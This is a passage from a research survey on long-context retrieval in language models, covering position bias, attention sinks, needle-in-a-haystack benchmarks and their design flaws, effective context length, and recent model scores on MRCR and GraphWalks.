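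A U-shaped influence profile does not require a position encoding either. Chowdhury removed RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 network and the profile hardly changed. RoPE may still matter in trained models, which can learn to use it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, cite earlier work that reduced the position effect by rescaling RoPE's rotations. Position encodings probably strengthen the advantage of the end of the input, but they are not needed to explain it.

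### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first token or first few tokens, even when those tokens mean little. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one even when no token is a useful match, and the first token is always available to attend to.

Sinks could worsen the dilution described above by taking weight away from the rest of the input. *FocuSFT* (2026) argues that sinks take a larger share of the weight as the input gets longer, and that the problem starts in training, because a model that gives little weight to the relevant text in long training examples also learns little about how to find it.

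It is less clear that sinks explain the advantage of the first passage. Liu and colleagues put an instruction before the passages in their prompts, so attention weight on the first token did not fall on the answer, and a sink would have to help nearby text indirectly.

Salvatore and colleagues tested this in models they had trained to recall lists, by disrupting the attention layers with strong sinks. The advantage for early items disappeared, and in two GPT-2 models the whole U-shaped curve did too. When the task was to recall only the last few items, performance did not change significantly. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage, so the first token did play a special role. But disrupting the sinks lowered accuracy across the whole list. This suggests that the models relied on sinks for recall in general, so sinks seem less likely to be a defect that draws attention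 away from the middle.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) offers evidence against a simple link between attention sinks and position bias. Models trained to predict every token put 31.6% of their attention on the first token (the sink), compared with 4.9% for models of the same design trained only to answer the final question. Recall was no different. The models did have a large position bias, but its direction reversed as inputs grew longer, and it did not vary with the strength of the sink.

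These findings are compatible if a model can come to depend on a sink that the task doesn't require. There may also be more than one kind of sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components and shows that disrupting any of them weakens, moves or removes it. Other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of these components, so a result about sinks in one model may not hold in another.

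### What training rewards

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the curve is a reasonable adaptation to the tasks a model learns. Some text requires information from anywhere earlier on, while much of it requires only what came just before. To see whether such a mixture could produce a U, they trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using tasks from research on human memory:

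- In free recall, all the models learned to repeat the whole list almost perfectly, and they tended to begin with the first item.
- In running span, the model had to repeat the last few items, between one and seven of them. The models did better on items closer to the end.
- When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now began from either end of the list.

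A second experiment, in which the models filled in missing symbols from a sequence, gave similar results. The models favoured the end because the combined training asked for the last items more often. The advantage for the start is more surprising because free recall rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues argue that it arises because the models process text in one direction. To check, they trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which also works through a list in order, favoured the start, but T5, an encoder-decoder model, did not.

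Wu and colleagues also found that training data mattered. Their small networks with a position encoding showed a U-shaped pattern when the training answers were always in the first or last position. The pattern did not appear when answers were spread evenly, even with the causal mask. In their experiments, the mask biased the networks towards the start, but the U appeared only when the data favoured both ends.

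This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because changing the training changed the curve. However, the tasks were very simple. The experiments show that a mixture of demands can produce a U-shaped curve, but neither team measured whether the web pages and books used to train commercial models contain the right mixture. In free recall, the preference for early items was mostly about which item the model listed first, and a model that starts with the first noun can still list all 64.

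### Models that attend in both directions

Diffusion language models are a useful comparison because they have no causal mask. They start with a response made of blanks and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. At each step, every token can attend to those before and after it. If the causal mask gives early text its advantage, diffusion models should not show that advantage.

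*Prefilling-dLLM* (Xiong, Han et al., 2026) tested the diffusion model Dream-7B on questions about several documents, with the answer placed at ten different positions. Accuracy was perfect at every position in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens and above, accuracy fell as the answer moved farther from the response. It did not recover at the start of the input, so the results did not form a U-shaped curve.

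This fits the causal-mask account, but Dream-7B differs from ordinary chatbots in its training as well as its attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The model was trained on inputs of only up to 2,000 tokens, and the researchers stretched its position encoding with a method called YaRN to test longer ones, which might explain the decay. They also tested each position with only 30 questions, so random error in a single score could be as large as 9 points, though it would be unlikely to produce a steady decline.

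However, in older tests by Liu and colleagues, Flan-UL2's scores formed a U-shaped curve on inputs longer than those it was trained on, even though it also read its input in both directions. A causal mask over the input is therefore not necessary for a U-shaped curve. For both Flan-UL2 and Dream-7B, position mattered little at lengths seen in training and much more beyond them.

### What happens when researchers correct the bias

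Chowdhury reports that Hsieh and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave more attention to the two ends of the input, whether or not the text there was relevant. When the researchers subtracted this positional effect from the attention, the models used the middle much better. This is good evidence that skewed attention contributes to the errors, whatever causes the skew.

*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit to this kind of correction. Attention sorting measures how much attention each document receives, moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt, and repeats the process several times. The experiment tested whether one round would be enough after removing the effect of position from the attention scores. Each prompt had about 28,000 tokens and contained one relevant document among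 roughly 166. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two versions of Llama-2 7B, one tuned to follow instructions and the other with its context window extended using YaRN.

| Method | Instruction-tuned version | YaRN version |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort, raw attention | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort, corrected attention | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

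The correction made no difference to the first model. For the second, it closed 37% of the gap between one sort and five. An automated research system designed and ran this study, and it chose the correction's settings using the same questions on which it reported results. That would tend to make the correction look better than it is, so the finding that it did not close the gap is more convincing than the exact size of the gain. But the study tested only whether corrected attention gives a better order for the documents. The model's own attention was still just as skewed when it read them, so this is a weaker test of the cause than the one by Hsieh and colleagues.

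For the first model, a single sort by raw attention moved the relevant document to an average position of 165 out of 166. The model was therefore already giving that document more attention than almost any other, wherever it had started. Yet its accuracy was 22 points lower without the move. The document may have received too little attention despite its high rank, or the later layers may have failed to use what the attention picked out.

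Training can also reduce the effect. Salvatore and colleagues mention earlier work that did so by training models to disregard position. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, an open model, through further training on long texts. At first, in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model assigned a particularly low probability to the right answer when the needle was between 30% and 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank substantially as training went on. Chowdhury found that ordinary training left the dip in influence intact, but that study used a much smaller model with 2,048-token inputs and did not measure whether the model could find an answer. Together, the two results suggest that a model can learn to retrieve facts from the middle of its input even if the dip in influence remains.

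### Which causes have experimental support?

The best-supported explanation of the U-shaped curve is a combination of one-directional processing and training. Changing either one altered the curve in small models, and further training reduced the dip in a larger one. The Flan-UL2 result shows that the causal mask cannot explain every case. Liu and colleagues found that only the larger Llama-2 models favoured the start. This is consistent with the mask theory, since larger models usually have more layers, but it doesn't test the theory because models of different sizes differ in too many other ways.

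There is some evidence that position encodings make models favour the end of the input, but not that they produce the whole curve. The evidence on attention sinks is mixed. Experiments that widened the needle's lead support dilution, but only as an explanation of the length effect. None of these experiments isolates a cause inside a leading commercial model, because outsiders cannot change such a model's training or inspect its attention.

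If training can shrink a position effect, that effect is not a permanent drawback of reading the full context. Dilution is harder to avoid, because a longer input can always add passages that compete closely with the relevant one for attention. External memory reduces the number of competing passages, but this may help less than the drop in number suggests. A search keeps the passages that most resemble the question, so it mostly removes weak competitors, which were receiving little attention anyway.

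## What do needle-in-a-haystack tests measure, and what do they leave out?

How strongly other text competes with the needle depends on what the test's designer puts in the haystack. In the earliest tests, almost nothing competed with the needle, and a model could score perfectly without understanding much of what it read.

### From a pass key to a grid

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) introduced passkey retrieval in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* to test whether a model could retrieve information from text far longer than it had seen in training. Their method added a marker to every block of text, which the model used to choose which earlier blocks to attend to. For the test, they hid a random number between 1 and 50,000 at a random place in filler that repeated the same five sentences, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue." They told the model to look for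 important information, gave the number twice, and asked for it at the end.

The unmodified LLaMA 7B, an open model trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, found the number in prompts slightly longer than that but failed completely in much longer ones. The version with markers still found it at 32,000 tokens. The test suited this purpose well because a model that can't find the only number among repeated sentences presumably can't reach it at all, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model can read a contract.

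Gregory Kamradt replaced the filler with real essays and varied the depth of the needle systematically. His test, which he published with its code as *Needle In A Haystack* in November 2023, works like this:

1. Join essays by the investor Paul Graham until the text reaches a chosen length.
2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, where 0% is the top of the text and 100% is the bottom.
3. Ask the model a question that only the needle answers.
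4. Score the answer. Kamradt had GPT-4 do the grading.
5. Repeat for every combination of depth and length, and shade each cell of a grid according to its score.

Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo, then a new model with a window of 128,000 tokens, at 15 needle depths and 15 text lengths. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, the model's recall dropped above 73,000 tokens when the needle was between 7% and 50% of the way down, but it found a needle at the very start whatever the length. Kamradt also tested Claude 2.1, at 35 depths and 35 lengths, and it did progressively worse as the text grew.

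These grids look more precise than they are. Kamradt notes on his charts in *LLM Context Length Testing* that he doubled the number of tests for the longer GPT-4 inputs. If that means two tries per cell, a model that finds the needle 90% of the time would still pass both tries 81% of the time. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a user of OpenAI's forum reran the test with 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, and GPT-4 found the needle every time. Only 7 of the 35 depths in the Claude chart lie in the middle half of the text, so an average over the whole grid would mostly reflect positions near the two ends, where models tend to do best.

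By 2024 the test no longer separated strong models from weak ones. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models. Nearly all of them had almost perfect scores on passkey retrieval and a version of Kamradt's test, but they did far worse on the paper's own harder tasks.

### When matching words is enough

A model can pass Kamradt's test by matching words. The needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco", and the question asks for the most fun thing to do there, so a keyword search would probably find the sentence. The shared words probably also give the needle much higher attention scores than other passages, which would protect it from dilution as the text grows.

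Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed this help by writing questions and needles with almost no words in common. In one example, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, a model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and make the connection while reading. The researchers tested 13 models, and at 32,000 tokens 11 of them scored at most half of what they had scored on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, but 32,000 tokens is only a quarter of the longest input GPT-4o could accept.

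Longer contexts lowered two small models' scores more on NoLiMa than on an easier test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes scores for both open models, unmodified, at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task from RULER, where questions usually share words with the passage that answers them, each lost only about 10 points from a score of around 85%. The two tests differ in more than word overlap. Both models already did badly on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, so they may have lacked some of the knowledge it requires.

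Chroma raises this objection in *Context Rot*, which counts 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs as needing outside knowledge and argues that the benchmark therefore tests knowledge and matching at once. The objection is weaker for a model like GPT-4o, which got nearly everything right when the input was short. The model evidently had the facts it needed, such as where a museum is, and a longer input would not remove them. Using those facts while searching through more text could still become harder, and NoLiMa can't separate that difficulty from the difficulty of matching.

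Chroma's experiment avoids the problem by varying similarity in small steps. For each of two questions, one about writing advice and one about search software, Chroma wrote eight needles that all answered the question but varied in how closely they resembled it. It measured resemblance with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then gave 18 models, including leading ones of mid-2025, the same pairs in longer and longer haystacks. In short inputs, the stronger models handled even the least similar pairs well, but as the input grew, their accuracy fell faster on those pairs than on more similar ones. Low similarity therefore made the effect of length worse, rather than simply making the pairs too hard.

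Chroma sells search software, so it benefits if customers believe that long prompts are unreliable. But it published the code for its experiments, which lets others check them, and its result on similarity agrees with NoLiMa's.

A model can answer correctly without using the needle. Hsieh and colleagues found that as inputs grew longer, the open model Yi-34B sometimes gave the same answers as it did when given no passages. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) rebuilt part of NoLiMa so that a model must also cite the needle as evidence. One version adds a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge, which should help distinguish models that follow the text from models that rely on their training.

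### What surrounds the needle

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims about whole books, criticizes needle tests on the grounds that a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to retrieve. That is plausible, but Claude 2.1's failure on Kamradt's test points the other way. Anthropic attributed the failure to the model's tendency not to rely on a sentence that looked out of place, so a model may fail to use an unrelated needle even if it is easier to notice.

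Chroma tested this by putting needles about writing advice and needles about search software into both a haystack of Graham's essays and a haystack of research papers. In the essays, where writing advice is a common theme, models did much better with the out-of-place needles about software. In the papers, the choice of needle made little difference. Chroma concluded that two topics were too few to answer the question.

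The result may be lopsided because the software needles resembled their questions more closely than the other needles did, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.83 against 0.45 to 0.78. If that made the software needles easier to find in general, it would add to their advantage from being out of place in the essays and cancel the other needles' advantage in the papers. Standing out would then have a real benefit, but Chroma's design can't confirm this.

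Chroma also shuffled the sentences in its haystacks, expecting the needle to stand out less when it no longer interrupted a line of argument, but all 18 models did better on the shuffled text. Chroma offers no firm explanation. Diluting the needle in more text can't account for the difference, because shuffling changes neither the number of tokens nor the words. Scores from tests with disordered filler may therefore overstate how well models find information in documents written to be read from beginning to end.

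Distractors are a more familiar problem, and their details matter. Chroma asked models for the best writing advice from a college classmate and included four distractors. In one set-up, the most damaging was advice from a high school classmate, which differed from the needle in one important detail. Models also fairly often answered with the *worst* advice from a college classmate.

Hsieh and colleagues went further and built haystacks entirely out of needles. Each sentence assigned a "magic number" to a different word, and the model had to return the number for one of them. With 256,000 tokens of such sentences, Yi-34B scored about 40 points lower than it did in ordinary text. It often returned a number from a sentence near the right one, as though it had found the right area of the text but couldn't pick out the exact sentence. A standard test would not reveal this weakness because it contains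 only one such sentence.

### Several needles, chains and counts

Many real questions depend on more than one fact. In March 2024 the software company LangChain extended Kamradt's test to several needles, and LangChain's *Multi Needle in a Haystack* reports that performance fell as it asked for more facts. RULER covers more ground, with 13 tasks in four groups:

- *Retrieval* includes finding one needle among similar ones, finding every value that belongs to one key, and answering several queries at once.
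- *Tracing* scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text. The model has to list every variable that ends up with the value 12345.
- *Aggregation* gives the model a long list of words and asks which are the most common.
- *Question answering* hides the paragraph with the answer among other paragraphs from the same collection.

The researchers ran 500 examples of each task at each length and studied Yi-34B's errors closely. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. When several values belonged to one key, it often repeated some and left out others. On the word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, it copied over 80% of its output from the worked example at the start of the prompt, which it never did with short inputs. On the same task, Mistral 7B sometimes answered with words like "the" and "a", which are common in English but not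 in the list.

Aggregation is the task least like finding a needle, because every word in the list counts towards the answer. A longer list also contains more words to keep count of, so a falling score reflects both the longer context and the harder counting.

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, focused on chains of linked key-value pairs. Like Liu and colleagues, they filled prompts with pairs of random strings, but they made the value in one pair the key of another. Given the first key, a model had to follow the chain from pair to pair and return the last value. Chains had between 2 and 25 steps, in inputs of up to 630,000 tokens.

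Most of the 17 models tested found a single value reliably in short inputs, and GPT-4o did so at every length it could accept. Following threads from one value to the next was much harder. Accuracy fell with each added step and with longer inputs, and for several models it dropped almost to zero in the longest ones. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when each step led further down the text than when it led back up.

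Models lost surprisingly little accuracy when they followed several threads at once instead of one. In inputs of 20,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as accurate with 25 short threads as with a few. Roberts and colleagues call such models "thread-safe", though the label could mislead, since a model's accuracy can be low with one long thread and no lower with five.

The prompts did not encourage models to write out their reasoning. A model that answers at once has to follow the whole chain without writing down the intermediate strings. Writing them down turns the task into a series of single lookups, so the results probably understate what the same models could have done step by step. They are also a poor guide to later models that reason in writing by default.

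Whether a test shows a position effect seems to depend a good deal on the task. With long lists of random strings, most models were less accurate when a single needle was near the middle, which agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues. Chroma found no position effect with needles in prose, but it did find one when it asked models to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among the repeats. The models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning.

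### Effective context length

These results led researchers to distinguish the context window that a developer advertises from the effective context length, the longest input on which a model still meets a chosen threshold score. Hsieh and colleagues set the threshold at 85.6%, the average score of the small model Llama-2 7B on RULER at 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results for some of the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier.

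| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5 | 66.6 |
| GLM4 9B | 1 million | 64,000 | 94.7 | 83.1 |
| Yi-34B | 200,000 | 32,000 | 93.3 | 77.3 |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3 | 65.0 |

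Ten of the 17 models passed the threshold at 32,000 tokens, although all 17 were advertised as supporting at least that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at 128,000 tokens, the longest length at which it was tested.

A single threshold doesn't show how far a model falls below it or how quickly its score declines. GLM4 and Llama 3.1 70B have the same effective length, but at 128,000 tokens GLM4 missed the threshold by 2.5 points and Llama by 19. LWM's score fell fairly slowly, but it failed at every length because it started below the threshold.

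Modarressi and colleagues instead used a relative threshold, the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-input score. Applying that rule to the RULER results, with the score at 4,000 tokens as the base, raises GLM4's effective length from 64,000 to at least 128,000 tokens and LWM's from under 4,000 to 16,000. A relative threshold is better for measuring how much length hurts performance, but an absolute one is more useful to someone who needs answers of a certain quality, whatever the cause of the errors.

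The task matters even more than the threshold. Roberts and colleagues required 75% accuracy and calculated a separate effective length for each task. When GPT-4o had to find one value, its effective length was 214,000 characters, which was all the random-string text that fitted in its window. It fell to 7,000 characters when the model had to follow a five-step thread. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two lengths were 169,000 and 4,000 characters. An effective length is therefore informative only alongside the task and threshold used to calculate it.

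Roberts and colleagues counted characters because models divide text into tokens differently. A pair of random strings took about 50 tokens for GPT-4o and 75 for Gemini 1.5. At that rate, Gemini's million-token window held about as many pairs as 700,000 GPT-4o tokens. The difference may be smaller for ordinary prose, but two models tested at "100,000 tokens" can still receive different amounts of text.

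### Shortening an input can remove the evidence

Researchers can test whether a shorter prompt helps by cutting part of a long one and comparing the scores, as long as the cut leaves the needle in place. If the cut removes the needle, the difference in scores combines the benefit of less noise with the harm from missing evidence.

In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi cut the middle out of BABILong prompts. Removing three quarters of each prompt left all the facts intact in only 0.8% of cases. On the simplest questions, in prompts that had started at 32,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 95% to 30%. When Arjmandi cut the same amount but kept the facts, accuracy was 95%. The first comparison shows only that models can't use facts they never received, but without the second, a researcher might conclude that models need long prompts.

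The 0.8% figure slightly overstates the damage because it counts a prompt as damaged if any fact is missing, even one the question doesn't depend on. That may be partly why GPT-5.5 still answered some questions correctly after the cut, though it could also have guessed, since the stories mention only six places.

The average scores also make it hard to judge how much removing filler helps. A quarter of the BABILong prompts contained no filler, so removing it left them unchanged. The gains that Arjmandi reports for the two weaker Claude models therefore probably understate the gains on prompts that did have filler. However, the typical prompt was only about 7,000 tokens long, and the method works only on tests where a program can recognise the evidence. On MRCR, a test built from long conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse after Arjmandi shortened the prompts, even though every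 exchange marked as relevant remained. The removed text may have helped in some way that the markings did not reflect.

An external memory system also shortens the input. If it scores worse than full-context reading, its search may have dropped the needle, or the model may have failed to use the text it received. A fair comparison has to record whether the needle was still in the shortened input.

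### Varying one thing at a time

A sound test would vary position, length, word overlap, distractors and the number of needles separately. None of the main tests does so for all five:

| Test | Position | Length | Word overlap | Distractors | Number of needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey retrieval | random | yes | no | no | no |
| Kamradt's test | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| RULER | not reported | yes | no | yes | yes |
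| NoLiMa | yes | yes | kept minimal | not in the main test | no |
| Needle Threading | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Context Rot | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

A researcher can isolate the effect of position by moving the same needle through an otherwise identical text, and the effect of length by adding text unrelated to the question. Distractors and extra needles should replace filler of the same length so that the prompt doesn't get longer. The effect of word overlap is more difficult to isolate, because rewording a question can itself make the question harder. The test therefore needs a short version of every prompt to confirm that the model can answer when there is almost nothing to search through.

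The main obstacle to testing these factors together is the number and length of the prompts. Five positions, five lengths, two levels of word overlap, three levels of distraction and three needle counts make 450 combinations. With 100 questions for each, that is 45,000 prompts per model, many of them very long. Chroma's needle experiments, which were large for the field, used about 194,000 prompts for 18 models, or roughly 11,000 each.

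## Do the models of 2026 still miss facts in long inputs?

The models of 2026 still miss facts in long inputs, but much less often than the models of 2023. The best ones use a passage almost equally well wherever it appears in a short prompt, and they can reproduce a particular passage from several hundred thousand tokens of text. They still lose accuracy when an answer depends on following links between many parts of a long input. The position of a passage also still affects how well small models use it, and some larger models have the same problem in languages other than English.

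### The 20-passage test on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test with eight newer models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. They took 500 questions in each of four languages from MLQA, a multilingual question set, and put the passage with the answer in the same five positions as in the original test. In the main experiment, the models did not reason at length before answering.

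The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
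| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English was 2.1 points, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original test. That is about ten questions out of 500, which is hard to tell from chance. The gap is the best of five scores minus the worst, so even a model unaffected by position would probably show a gap of about a point. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because most of the models still showed a shallow U-shaped curve, scoring somewhat better when the passage was near the start or end than when it was in the middle.

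The new version of the test was easier than the original because Li and colleagues picked their distractors at random from the same question set. The easier distractors can't account for all of the improvement, since the 2023 models still had trouble when Liu and colleagues tried random passages. The comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo also exaggerates the progress, because that model had an unusually large gap. Claude-1.3 had a gap of only about 4 points in 2023, even with the harder distractors.

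The inputs were short, too. The 20 passages in the original test totaled about 2,900 tokens, and if the new ones were similar in length, they would fill about 0.3% of a million-token window. The results are good evidence that position has little effect on large models in a prompt of that size, at least in English, but they don't show what happens in a prompt a hundred times as long.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position, but their results mainly show that the smallest model is more sensitive than the others. Averaged over the four languages, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.1 for both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4, although DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B.

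DeepSeek-V4's average gap is high largely because of Arabic, where both DeepSeek models had gaps of more than 6 points. That is about 30 questions out of 500, too many to dismiss easily as chance. But GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B had their smallest gaps in Arabic. The differences may come from how much Arabic text each developer used in training, but the experiment did not test this.

Li and colleagues found much larger differences between languages in a second experiment, where the prompts were far too short for length to matter. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, asked them to reason step by step, and moved the right answer from option A to B, C and D. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied by 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by no more than 3.4 points in any of the five languages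 tested, which included Japanese.

Preferring one of four options is a different failure from overlooking a passage, and the pattern was different too. Models generally did best when the right answer came first, and accuracy did not rise again when it came last. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model that handles position well in English may not do so in every language.

### Reasoning before answering

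Many newer models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When Li and colleagues turned this on for the two DeepSeek models, accuracy in the 20-passage test became more even across positions. The researchers call models that reason this way "nearly immune to position bias". That is a strong claim to base on two models from one developer, especially since both already had gaps of less than 3 points in English without the reasoning.

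The multiple-choice experiment covers more models. In English, adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the average gap across the eight models from 8.0 points to 3.5. It helped most where the gap was large:

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
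| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Worked examples without reasoning could make the gap much larger. With five of them in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew to 56.9 points, compared with 5.5 points when the five examples included reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in the examples may have been unevenly spread across the answer letters, which taught the model to prefer some letters over others.

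An analysis of what reasoning fixed in the 20-passage test covered 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions when it reasoned. The reported percentages imply that, without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting information in about 25 cases and cited documents but left out the most relevant one in about 18. The remaining 22 or so had no clear explanation. The number of conflicts is surprising for a test with randomly chosen distractors, and suggests that some of the distractors were relevant to the question. The analysis also leaves out questions on which reasoning made the model worse, so it can't show how large the net benefit was.

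Reasoning may help partly because whatever a model writes becomes part of its input. If it copies the relevant sentence into its reasoning, that sentence is then close to the answer, where most models use text well. Tang and colleagues got a similar benefit by moving the relevant document to the end of the prompt. Reasoning also lets a model compare candidate passages before choosing one.

This works only if the model picks out the right passage to reason about, and *Lost in the Noise* found that similar distractors can mislead it. Reasoning also takes time and tokens, and it can make the accuracy curve more even but lower. On the multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V4 was less accurate overall with its reasoning mode on, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to overthinking simple questions.

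### Reproducing one reply out of eight

The most informative recent scores on exact retrieval from longer inputs come from MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). In OpenAI's version, the prompt is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. In the eight-needle setting, the user makes the same request eight times, such as for a poem about tapirs, and gets a different reply each time. At the end, the user asks for a particular one, such as the third, and the model has to reproduce it word for word. The closer the model's text is to the right reply, the higher the score.

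This is much harder than finding a sentence about a sandwich among essays on startups. A search for "tapir" would find all eight poems, and the seven wrong ones are very similar to the right one. To choose between them, the model has to keep track of their order.

OpenAI published these scores for the second version of the test in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
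|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points when the conversation grew beyond 512,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra lost fewer than 4, and at the greatest length it fell short of a perfect score by about a seventh as much as the older model. Astra's inputs were more than 30 times as long as the lists of random strings that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with in 2023.

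Each figure is the model's best result across effort settings, which control how much computation the model uses to answer. Results may be worse at the default setting, or at a lower setting chosen to save time or money.

A single average also can't show whether position still matters in inputs this long. If the requested replies were spread evenly through the conversation and all of Astra's shortfall came from one fifth of it, its score for that fifth would be about 81.5%, even though its overall score was 96.3%. There is no evidence that its errors cluster this way, but ruling that out would require scores for each position.

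### Following links through a long input

GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, requires a model to connect facts as well as find them. The prompt contains a long list of one-way links between points called nodes, each named by a string of random-looking characters. A tiny version might contain these four links:

- a1 → b2
- a1 → c3
- b2 → d4
- c3 → e5

In the *parents* task, the model gets a node and must list every node that links to it. The parent of d4, for instance, is b2. In the *breadth-first search* task, it must list all the nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. To list the nodes two steps from a1, it must first find b2 and c3, then follow their links to d4 and e5. The parents task can be done in one pass through the list, because the string to look for is given at the start. In the search task, each step after the first depends on the nodes found in the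 previous step.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives scores at two input lengths. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, so its results should also be a good guide to Fable 5. The scores are F1 out of 100, so wrong nodes lower a model's score.

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million |
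|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

As the input grew, Mythos 5 lost only 2.5 points on the parents task but nearly 12 on the search task, which requires combining facts. This is the clearest sign that the best models now have more trouble combining facts than finding them, because the comparison uses the same model, the same kind of text and the same input lengths.

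At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 had almost no trouble finding links. In four of its five runs on the parents task it missed one node, always in the same problem, and in the fifth it missed none. Yet it scored only 91.1 on the search task at the same length, so its errors there probably came from losing track of the search, such as by forgetting a branch or miscounting steps, rather than from overlooking a line in the list.

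At a million tokens, failures to find a link probably contribute too. Even if a model gets each lookup right 97.5% of the time, it will get nine in a row right only about 80% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. A larger graph may also have more nodes to visit at each step, so some of the drop may come from a bigger task rather than from length alone.

Some strong models still had trouble finding exact matches at this length in mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly perfect on the parents task at 256,000 tokens but lost 16 points at a million, and GPT-5.5 lost almost 32. GPT-5.5 is older than both OpenAI models in the MRCR table, so its scores are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would perform.

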